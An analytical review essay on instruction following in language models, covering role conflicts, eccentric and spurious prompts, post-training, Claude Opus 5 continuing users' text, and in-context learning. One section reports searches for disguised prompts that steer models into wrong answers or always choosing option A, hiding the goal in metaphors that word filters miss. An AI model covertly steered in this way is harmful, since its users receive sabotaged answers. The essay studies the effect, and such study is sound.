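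When nothing contradicted an instruction, the models followed it 75–91% of the time. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system message far less often, with averages from 10% for Qwen-7B to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Larger models were not reliably better, since GPT-4o averaged 41%, less than GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message usually helped, but the best result was only 64%, from GPT-4o on short prompts. The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20% of its answers.

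When neither demand had priority, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving keywords out to including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models prefer lowercase because it is common in training text.

They also tried social cues, with both demands in the user's message. One demand came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one from a paper in *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or one from 90% of experts and the other from a minority. They counted only answers that met exactly one of the two demands, and measured how often it was the one with priority:

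| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues, which models pick up in pre-training, influence them more than the system and user roles do. Their results support a narrower claim. Each demand had priority half the time, so a model that ignored the roles or cues would score 50%. Qwen-7B's 14% therefore means the roles influenced it strongly, but in the wrong direction, while the executive shifted its score by only four points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern more often than with the executive. Only the expert majority had the expected effect on all three models.

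It is unclear why the models so often follow the user's message over the system message. This may be because the user's message comes last and contains the task, but repeating the task in the system message lowered compliance further in five of the six models on short prompts. The models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer hold.

### Irrelevant and eccentric prompts

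Some experiments suggest that the meaning of a prompt sometimes matters less than one would expect. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) cites an early example from 2022, in which Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick showed that, after a little further training, models could do as well with highly irrelevant prompts as with relevant ones. Misleading prompts sometimes worked too. The further training makes these results less puzzling, because a model that has just practised a task may not need the prompt to identify it.

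Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested models without further training. They combined phrases such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!" into 60 system messages, and gave them to three models with up to 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They found no general pattern. When Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning, it averaged 40% accuracy with these messages and 35% without any. When Llama2-70B had to answer directly, it did best with no system message.

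Battle and Gollapudi then had each model write and improve its own prompts automatically. The most famous result came from Llama2-70B, which wrote a prompt telling the model to "plot a course through this turbulence" and to begin its answer as a captain's log. They remark that an affinity for Star Trek apparently improves the model's mathematical reasoning.

Battle and Gollapudi's own figures don't support this. With the Star Trek prompt, the model solved 66% of the 50 problems used to tune the prompt, but only 52% of 50 other problems. With no system message, it solved 60% of those other problems. The difference is four problems, and a score of 60% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the prompt may have had no effect. They ranked prompts by the average score on the two sets, so the Star Trek prompt's ranking partly reflected its score on the problems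 used to tune it.

### The search for spurious prompts

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for irrelevant prompts on purpose, and tested them on questions that they had kept out of the search. They call a prompt spurious if its wording has nothing to do with the task. The search is a kind of selective breeding:

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 system prompts. Its instructions tell it to avoid the subject of the task and any advice on solving it, and in the case of maths to favour a mysterious mood, with things like sealed chambers and silent rites.
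2. A filter discards any prompt that contains a banned word. For maths problems, the banned words include "equation", "calculate", "number" and "fraction".
3. The target model answers a batch of training questions under each remaining prompt.
4. The five prompts with the highest accuracy go back to the generator, which writes 24 variations on them. This happens three times, each time with mostly new questions.
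5. The best prompts from all rounds compete on a separate validation set, and the winner goes on to the test questions.

In one winning prompt for GSM8K, the model is an archivist who burns each inquiry until a single charred mark remains, and its words should be "minimal and heavy".

Batorski and colleagues ran the search for four models and seven benchmarks. Two benchmarks consist of maths problems, four test knowledge of medicine, science and other subjects, and the last, MuSR, consists of stories such as murder mysteries. For comparison, they used seven standard prompts, including "think step by step", and PromptWizard, a program that optimises a prompt for a known task. They also searched for one "universal" prompt per model that would serve for all seven benchmarks. The average accuracies were as follows:

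| Model | Think step by step | PromptWizard | Spurious, one per benchmark | Spurious, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The spurious prompts did no better than "think step by step" on the smallest model. On Llama-3.2-1B, another standard prompt slightly outperformed them, and on OLMo-3-7B they roughly tied with PromptWizard. They did much better on Qwen3.5-27B, where they beat PromptWizard by five points and "think step by step" by thirteen.

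### Did the length limit handicap the ordinary prompts?

The ordinary prompts did suspiciously badly on Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen reports that this model scores 86.1 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, and 85.5 on a subset of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Batorski and colleagues measured only 41.9 and 33.3 with the prompt "think step by step", and guessing alone would give 25 on GPQA. Different settings and different questions could explain some of this gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

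I think a length limit is the likeliest culprit.

The software cut off every response after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A model that reasons step by step about a graduate physics question may need far more than that, and if it gives its answer on the last line, the cutoff removes the answer. A prompt that makes the model terse would then raise the score without making the model better at physics. Batorski and colleagues did not vary the limit, so this is an inference, but several of their results fit it.

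On Qwen3.5-27B, the gains over "think step by step" were largest on benchmarks whose questions tend to need long working, at 25 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA. There was no gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where both prompts scored about 96%. The universal prompt for this model is relevant to the task. It is an instruction to remove "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and give only the answer, and it did as well on average as the seven tailored prompts.

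Batorski and colleagues also had the generator write prompts made mostly of gibberish strings such as "b9#yk-w3", with a few English words to keep the task going. With Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts scored 55.2% on GPQA, against 54.4% for the readable spurious prompts and 41.1% for the best standard prompt. But the English words in the published example include "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more". Batorski and colleagues take the result as proof that structural constraints alone can change behaviour. That is compatible with the length explanation, because an instruction to write one character is a structural constraint.

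The winning prompts for MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, fit this explanation less well. The one for Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a scribe at work by candlelight, which ought to use up tokens, yet it scored 46%, compared with 33% for "think step by step". The test set apparently had only 100 problems, so the difference is about two standard errors, and the blunt universal prompt scored higher, at 51%. Even so, the scribe prompt's result is the one here that most needs repeating with a higher token limit.

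### Did the prompts hint at the goal?

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models choose wrong answers, always choose option A, or give even numbers, primes or numbers below 10. Some of these prompts worked better than a direct instruction. On OpenBookQA, Llama-3.2-1B chose option A 82% of the time under a spurious prompt, but only 35% of the time when told "Always pick the first answer".

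The published examples reveal the goal through metaphors, which a filter for banned words can't catch. For wrong answers, the instructions to the generator suggested treating the most likely option as a trap. One resulting prompt has the model play a weaver and pick the option that "feels like a mistake in the weave". A prompt for option A describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. The prompt for primes requires a result that cannot be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is a reasonable definition of a prime number.

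The accuracy prompts contain milder hints. For GPQA, the prompt for the smallest model describes four figures labelled A to D, three with broken shadows and one with a solid shadow, and asks for the letter of the solid one. This is a disguised multiple-choice question with one right answer. Batorski and colleagues compared the models' activations and found that spurious prompts are no closer to the task descriptions than random text is. But this check averages over a whole prompt and compares it with the task rather than with a goal such as "choose wrongly".

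If the prompts work because of the hints, the models are following figurative instructions, which is interesting but much less mysterious. The comparison with direct orders is also uneven, because each spurious prompt was the best of up to 96 candidates, while each direct order was a single sentence that nobody had optimised.

The number experiments suggest that vague hints have limits. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime 66% of the time when ordered to, and 15% of the time under the spurious prompt. Across all four models, the spurious prompts produced 69–75% even numbers and 14–15% primes. Because these rates are so similar across models, they may only reflect how often the answers to these problems are even or prime. Batorski and colleagues don't report the rates under a neutral prompt, which would settle the question.

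Batorski and colleagues tested whether the prompts found for OLMo-3-7B also worked on other models and subjects. The GSM8K prompt scored 90% on OLMo but 38% on Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose own prompt scored 53%. On Llama-3.2-1B it scored 37%, close to the 39% that model's own prompt scored. Transfer between subjects was worse. On GSM8K, the prompt for medical questions scored 14% with OLMo and nearly zero with the two smaller models, perhaps because it specified a letter as the answer when the problems needed a number. The researchers conclude that most of these prompts exploit quirks of one model and one benchmark. The success of the universal prompt on Qwen3.5-27B suggests that the largest gains had a simpler cause.

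### Prompts that nobody can read

Some effective prompts are not language. Kervadec and colleagues studied two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. A person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y the answer. A program called AutoPrompt instead searches the model's vocabulary for five tokens that make the right answers likely on training examples. One prompt it found was "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]".

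On OPT-1.3b, such prompts averaged 46% accuracy, compared with 29% for prompts written by people. They did better despite having about 75 times the perplexity, a measure that rises as the model gives a text less probability. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a prompt works better the closer it is to the training text, though earlier research found that among prompts written by people, more predictable ones tend to work better.

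The comparison was not quite fair, because AutoPrompt could learn from up to 1,000 examples of each kind of question, while people wrote their prompts without that help. A token like "Antarctica" may work partly by making common answers more likely. But the effect also depends on what the model has learned, since the same search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b produced prompts with almost no accuracy.

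Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, removed much of this unfairness by asking for imitation instead of accuracy. They started from a readable prompt $p^*$, sampled continuations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the model, and searched for an unreadable prompt $p$ that made the same continuations about as likely. The search minimised

$$d(p^* \| p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\right]$$

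which estimates how much worse $p$ is than $p^*$ at producing those continuations. They did this for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model of their own that read whole words, so that the results would be easier to interpret.

In the small model, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers." To find out which tokens mattered, Melamed and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured the change with the same formula. Usually, one token had a much larger effect than the rest. In the Tom example it was the final full stop, with a score of 16.2, followed by "Bee" with 2.8. The top token was most often punctuation, while nouns were the most common kind of token overall.

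Readable prompts showed the same pattern, and the full stop in the original sentence scored 14.8. This is because, without a full stop, the model would probably continue the same sentence instead of starting a new one. But for the two models whose training text Melamed and colleagues could search, unreadable prompts relied more than readable ones on tokens that are rare in that text.

Human and machine-made prompts also produce different activations. Kervadec and colleagues measured how much the sets of active units in the feed-forward layers overlapped between prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while many of those typical of machine-made prompts responded to code fragments and odd symbols. Melamed and colleagues could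 also tell the two kinds of prompt apart with probes that used only a few activations.

These differences may not be why the prompts work. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, unreadable prompts generally became less effective by about as much as readable ones. In models with post-training, the two kinds of prompt led to predictions that were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. So a model can produce the same behaviour through partly different processing. Neither study explains how units that respond to code fragments help a model name the right continent.

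### How such findings go wrong

When many prompts are tested, the best scorer can look better than the rest even if all are equally good. Suppose 96 prompts would each give 60% accuracy in the long run, and each is tested on 50 questions. If the errors were independent, the best would score about 77% by luck, then fall back to 60% on new questions. In practice the prompts share the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. A separate test set removes this bias, and Batorski and colleagues used one. It does not help when the scoring itself is flawed. If a length limit penalises long answers, for example, the search will favour prompts that produce short ones, and these prompts will also score well on the test questions.

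Small tests and single runs add to the problem. Batorski and colleagues report the spread over three runs for the spurious prompts and PromptWizard, but only one figure for each standard prompt. Judging from their scores, they used about 90 test questions for GPQA and 50 for MuSR, where one question is worth two points. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in sampling, but it doesn't show how a slightly different wording would have scored. Kutomanov cites a study that reworded IFEval tasks and gave credit only when a model passed every version. Scores fell by up to 62%, and by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model.

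Scoring by exact match can make a formatting problem look like a lack of ability. Battle and Gollapudi had to add a step so that "30,000" would match "30000". For Llama2-13B, they measured 7% on GSM8K without written reasoning and 43% with it. Meta had reported 29% but hadn't published the prompt it used. Differences this large between test set-ups exceed most of the effects people attribute to eccentric wording.

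Looser scoring has the opposite fault. When Harada and colleagues had another language model judge the answers to ten demands, it passed 66% of the answers, while the program passed 21%. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, uses only program checks, but these also have flaws. When *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 of the keyword reports, it dropped 52 because the model had just pasted in the list. Program checks also can't cover demands such as playing a lighthouse keeper, so the most unusual demands are often the hardest to measure reliably.

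## How much of instruction following comes from post-training?

A base model that receives the lighthouse instruction may add more rules, such as "Sign every entry with your initials. Never mention the mainland," because lists of rules usually continue that way. The post-trained version would probably write a logbook entry. Researchers disagree about how post-training produces this difference.

On one view, it teaches the model a skill. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) describes base models such as GPT-3 as able to do new tasks after a few examples, but unable to follow arbitrary requests. Instruction tuning on many kinds of task then teaches them to do so. On the other view, the base model has already picked up most of what it needs from the recipes, exam papers and forum replies in its training text, and post-training brings this out. (Marks and colleagues hold a version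 of this view, in which post-training refines a character that the base model could already produce.)

Both views predict that the post-trained model will play the lighthouse keeper better than the base model, so comparing the two can't show which view is right. The views make different predictions about the base model. If post-training teaches the skill, the base model should break the odder demands, such as describing the past when someone asks about the future, even when the prompt makes it obvious that an answer comes next. Compliance after post-training should then depend on how many instructions the training examples contained and how varied they were. If post-training brings out a skill the base model already has, the base model should give an entry that meets all five demands a higher probability than a similar entry that breaks one. Almost any change that gets it to answer the prompt,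 instead of continuing the list of rules, should then produce a passable entry.

A base model may fail to follow an instruction given without examples even when it has the ability to do the task, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) therefore gave base models worked examples before each test. With these examples, the models could already write lists of 20 items in roughly the requested proportions, one of the abilities the paper studied.

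### Training on answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the least training that would make a base model follow instructions. They used Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, two small open models that are now several generations old. Their main training set was LIMA, which has 1,030 requests with carefully chosen answers.

Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of each answer given its request. Hewitt and colleagues deleted the requests and trained the models on the answers alone, a method they call response tuning. The models could learn what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting the model to produce nonsense and running the experiment mainly to make sure the method didn't work.

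Response tuning worked fairly well. Another language model compared each model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Two equally good models would each win 50% of such comparisons. The response-tuned models won 43.3% (Llama) and 43.7% (OLMo), while the untouched base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. The training answers might have revealed the requests by restating them, but Hewitt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of LIMA answers begin this way. When they removed most of the restatements, OLMo still won 43.3%.

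"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" suggests that base models have already learned to match answers to requests. The test used pairs of requests and measured how often a model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to the other one. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore did not improve the matching in either model. On this account, the base model gives the right answer a higher probability than other answers, but gives text that isn't an answer, such as another question, a higher probability still. Response tuning, which trains a model on answers without their requests, makes answers of every kind more likely. The right answer then becomes the most likely text, because the model already ranked it above the other answers.

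This is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to teach the link between a request and its answer. But the ranking test is easy, because the two answers are usually about different things. Even a model that only stays on topic would rank a tiramisu recipe above a biography as the continuation of a question about tiramisu. Testing the lighthouse instruction would require a harder comparison, between two entries about the same weather, only one of which contains "because".

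### Training on one narrow task

Perhaps the models still needed to learn what good answers look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on answers that would be bad replies to most requests. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of five narrow tasks, this time with the requests included, and then gave the copies general requests. These were the win rates against the same kind of instruction-tuned opponent:

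| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems could write a reasonable answer to a request for something else. Models fine-tuned on chess games were the exception, and answered nearly everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

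The narrow training did leave traces. The maths examples all end with four hash signs and a whole number. When a new request closely resembled a maths problem, the maths-trained model answered in the full style of those examples. For most other requests it wrote ordinary prose, but often still ended with the hash signs and a number. No instruction asked for this ending, which came from the maths examples.

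These results count against the idea that models follow instructions because they were trained on varied ones. They count less against the weaker idea that varied training makes a model good at following instructions, because every narrowly trained model lost most of its comparisons with a model trained on about a thousand varied requests.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then did away with training and wrote a program of about 20 lines that adjusts the base model's probabilities. At each step, the program gives every token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$, which depends at most on the text $x$ so far. The combined probability is

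$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v} p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, e^{r(v,x)}}$$

A score of 0 leaves a token's relative probability alone, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55. There are three rules:

1. The token that ends the answer gains score steadily, reaching +15 at the 250th token. Base models tend to go on and on, and this makes them stop.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. For example, the opening angle bracket gets −4, because base models tended to repeat the formatting marks of the prompt. "I" and "should" also lose probability, because the models used them to begin needless refusals.
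3. Every token that the answer already contains gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to 22%. Without this, the base model often wrote one reasonable sentence and then variations on it.

None of the rules refers to the content of the request. With them, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4%. Removing the first rule cut this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%.

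Such a small change can matter because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that the base model starts its answer with an angle bracket with probability 0.5 and with "Wind" with probability 0.2 (made-up figures). Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model would always write the bracket and then probably copy out more formatting. The second rule reduces 0.5 to about 0.009 before rescaling, so the model writes "Wind" instead and then continues the logbook entry according to the base model's own probabilities.

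Earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which Hewitt and colleagues cite, also suggests that few choices need to change. The base model would have picked about 78% of the tokens that its post-trained version wrote. But the change could still be complex. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which other moves to change, and how, could be very hard. The three rules are stronger evidence that the change is simple, since they show that one crude recipe can produce some instruction following.

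The rules take the base model only part of the way, though. A win rate of 24.4% means that the judge preferred the other answer about three times out of four, and that answer came from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,030 examples. The low starting point also makes the rules look more effective than they are. A base model that repeats formatting marks loses almost every comparison, so much of the gain may come from no longer producing obviously broken output. Hewitt and colleagues describe the sample answers as coherent, but consider only one of those they print really good. The judge also rated general quality, which is a poor guide to whether a model could follow five unusual instructions at once.

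Hewitt and colleagues also put their own knowledge into the rules, because they had watched how the base model failed and had adjusted the scores on a set of practice requests. Hewitt thinks narrow training probably does not teach models these particular rules. The experiment shows that some simple change can produce instruction following, but not which change training makes.

The "base" models may already have had instruction training. Developers increasingly mix instructions and answers into pre-training data, and Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Meta had not done this with Llama 2. They also tested OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added such data. OLMo gave similar results for response tuning and for most of the narrow tasks, but Hewitt and colleagues report the three-rule experiment only for Llama. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025)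 warns that recent base models may also have learned from the outputs of other language models, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such text. If a base model was trained on millions of chatbot answers, its ability to follow instructions may come from other models' post-training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial", and that performance on many tasks keeps improving as the number of post-training examples grows well beyond a thousand.

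Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea into a quantity that researchers can estimate. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model for free:

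$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many methods and kept the shortest programs they found, though shorter ones may exist.

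Some of the programs were very short. The base models scored below 30% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

They tested instruction following with IFEval, comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training. The best score they could reach with Olmo3-7B was 26.6% with random parameters and 68.5% after pre-training. (Random text presumably passes some of the checks, such as a ban on using a certain word.) But reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, improved the score little.

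This finding gives some support to both views. Three megabytes is tiny compared with the terabytes of text in pre-training, which fits the view that post-training brings out an existing ability. But it is far more than a hint about formatting, and a developer who had to supply it would reasonably call that teaching. Post-training also raised the best score itself for SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 49.6% to 70.5%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that post-training for both models included training data for IFEval and GSM8K, which may explain part of the effect.

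Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by including the target score in the definition. A model can need very little information to reach 70% and a great deal to reach 95%, so slow improvement at the top does not refute the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues had argued in 2025 that reasoning is not superficial because retraining only a model's output layer does little for it. The reply is that this method gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure is weak evidence about what better methods could achieve. Both replies are fair, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Without a threshold, it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

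Two other comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-training affects how models use an ability more than the ability itself. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models could keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve scores overall on an implicit test of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Stolfo and colleagues found that steering directions taken from post-trained models also improve compliance in base models, which suggests that base models already have something for those directions to act on.

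Post-training can also make some instructions harder to follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* took the difference between a tuned model's parameters and its base model's, and added it to the base model in steps. As more of the difference was added, the model's random choices strayed further from the requested proportions. If the lighthouse instruction required each of eight wind directions equally often, the base model might do better than the tuned one, provided it answered at all.

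Most of this evidence concerns training on example answers, but developers now also train models heavily by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) separated the two stages in OLMo-2-1B, a small base model. A minimal set of examples showing only the required answer format was enough for the first stage, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The study covers one model and tasks with checkable answers, and its suggestion that larger models need even fewer examples is a guess.

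If the result holds more widely, the superficial alignment hypothesis fits the first stage of post-training much better than the second. A similar distinction would then apply to the two parts of the lighthouse instruction. Opening with the wind direction is a matter of form, which a base model could pick up from a few examples. Explaining causes for several paragraphs without "because" takes sustained control, which developers could train directly by rewarding answers that pass a check. Post-training may explain the success of an assistant trained like this in a way that it did not for the models of 2024.

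### When Claude Opus 5 continued the user's message

In late July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released, sometimes continued their messages instead of answering them. This happened when a message ended as if more text would follow. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from blogs and forums. Anthropic does not release its base models, so nobody outside the company could compare these outputs with the base model's.

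The most systematic test came from the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), whose author had Claude run the experiments and draft the analysis, and had an OpenAI model review both. The test comprised 649 requests sent through Amazon's cloud service and 720 sent directly to Anthropic's. Messages that contained only certain formatting marks often led to whole essays, short stories or technical documents. Ten identical requests produced answers from 17 to 4,867 tokens long.

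When the user's message broke off inside a document header, the model sometimes began its reply mid-word, extending the user's last word into a longer one. The blog takes this as proof that the model was continuing the user's text, since a stray piece of the hidden chat format could not fit the exact letters the user had typed. But when an ordinary English sentence broke off mid-word, the model pointed out all 12 times that the message seemed incomplete.

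Context made a large difference. With no system prompt, 7 to 10 of every 12 replies to one particular message, sent through Anthropic's own service, were documents. With a short system prompt explaining that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of 24 were. When the model was told only that it was a helpful assistant, 9 of 12 were.

Other people's success varied widely. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum thread, one commenter got the effect about 70% of the time in Anthropic's chat app. Another failed more than 30 times in the app but succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not produce it at all. Reports also differed on which other Claude models produced it. In *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), Luke Nicholls collected several hundred outputs, but he could no longer produce the effect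 reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August.

The most popular explanation was that the unfinished message made the model behave like a base model again. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #179 Part 2*, first doubted this and then accepted it, but warned that the prompts people used pushed the outputs in particular directions. A second explanation is that the model confused the user's role with its own. A comment on *Edward James Young's Shortform*, about an earlier case of a Claude model writing a user's part, notes that any base model can predict what users write, and that marker tokens normally keep the two sides of a chat apart. Such confusion would fit a result from Austin's Nerdy Things, in which the model twice wrote what looked like a user's message and then reasoned about it as if a user had sent it. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that treats the user's turn as unfinished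 would plausibly continue it.

A third group of users saw traces of post-training in the outputs. Many outputs were imaginary chats about mental illness, delusions or attempts to get round Claude's rules, which one commenter attributed to safety training. Another replied that people were more likely to post such outputs than ordinary ones like recipes. Nicholls, who studies delusions linked to AI, had the app's memory feature on, and many of the outputs reworked details of Nicholls's life and research. Some users feared that they were reading other people's private messages. Nicholls thinks this extremely unlikely, since even the supposed users' messages contained phrases typical of Claude.

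Those phrases also count against the idea that users had reached an untouched base model. Post-training had evidently shaped the text, and it may even have taught the model to write users' messages, because it exposes a model to many of them. Nicholls found no public comment from Anthropic, and the company does not appear to have explained the behaviour since.

The episode supports the modest claim that a heavily post-trained model can still continue a text when nothing indicates that it should reply. It doesn't show that the model only ever continues the user's text. The same model noticed broken-off sentences, and it asked what the user wanted when given a short description of the situation. It is hard to say how well the lighthouse instruction would have worked as a system prompt, because it refers to answers and to someone who asks but never mentions a user or a chat.

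## Does the model infer the task from the prompt, or learn it on the spot?

Post-training may explain why a model treats the lighthouse instruction as something to follow, but it doesn't explain how the model works out from the prompt what to do. Researchers have mostly studied this with examples instead of instructions. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes giving GPT-3 the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". Two examples are enough to indicate that the next word should be a nationality and not, say, an occupation, although nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from lists of examples.

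During in-context learning, a model adapts to information in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. There are two main accounts of how this works. On the Bayesian account, the model has already learned many tasks in training, and the prompt helps it identify the right one. On the weight-update account, processing the prompt has the same effect as brief extra training. Both accounts have difficulty explaining how models follow an unusual instruction, because the model presumably didn't learn the task in training and the prompt often contains no examples to train on.

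### The prompt as evidence

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography remains a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model predicts its words better if it infers early what kind of document it is processing. They call this hidden kind the latent concept. When the model later receives a prompt, it infers the latent concept in the same way.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for a concept. The account then holds that

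$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc$$

This is a weighted average of the answers that would be likely under each concept. The weight $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concept given the prompt, which researchers call the model's belief in it. (The answer also depends on the user's question, which this short form leaves out.)

Bayes' rule gives the weights as $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. If we compare a concept $c$ with an alternative $c'$, then $p(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

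$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how much more common $c$ was than $c'$ in training. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better $c$ predicts the prompt than $c'$ does. If the prompt has several parts that are independent of each other once the concept is fixed, each part adds its own term to the evidence.

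Any part of a prompt that fits two possible tasks equally well doesn't help the model tell which one is meant. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The examples fit both naming the capital and naming the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals. In one of the paper's experiments, models had to name a sport for each country. Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time when given eight examples that pointed clearly to national or traditional sports, and 20% of the time when given eight that fitted several rules.

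A list of examples also differs from ordinary text. Biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, and rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a list of examples might. Each jump adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that the model still infers the right concept given enough examples, as long as the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps.

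They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. The networks became more accurate as the number and length of examples in the prompt increased. When all the training text came from a single concept, extra examples made no difference. This supports the idea that in-context learning comes from having to tell concepts apart, at least in text this simple.

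### How a longer prompt could cause a sudden change

We can apply the formula to the lighthouse instruction using made-up numbers. Suppose there are only two concepts: the logbook of a keeper with peculiar rules, and an ordinary helpful answer. Let the prior odds of the logbook be 1 to 1,000, and let each demand in the prompt multiply the odds by 4.

| Demands in the prompt | Odds of the logbook | Belief in the logbook |
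|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 256 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 6 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 80% |
| 8 | 65,536 to 1,000 | 98% |

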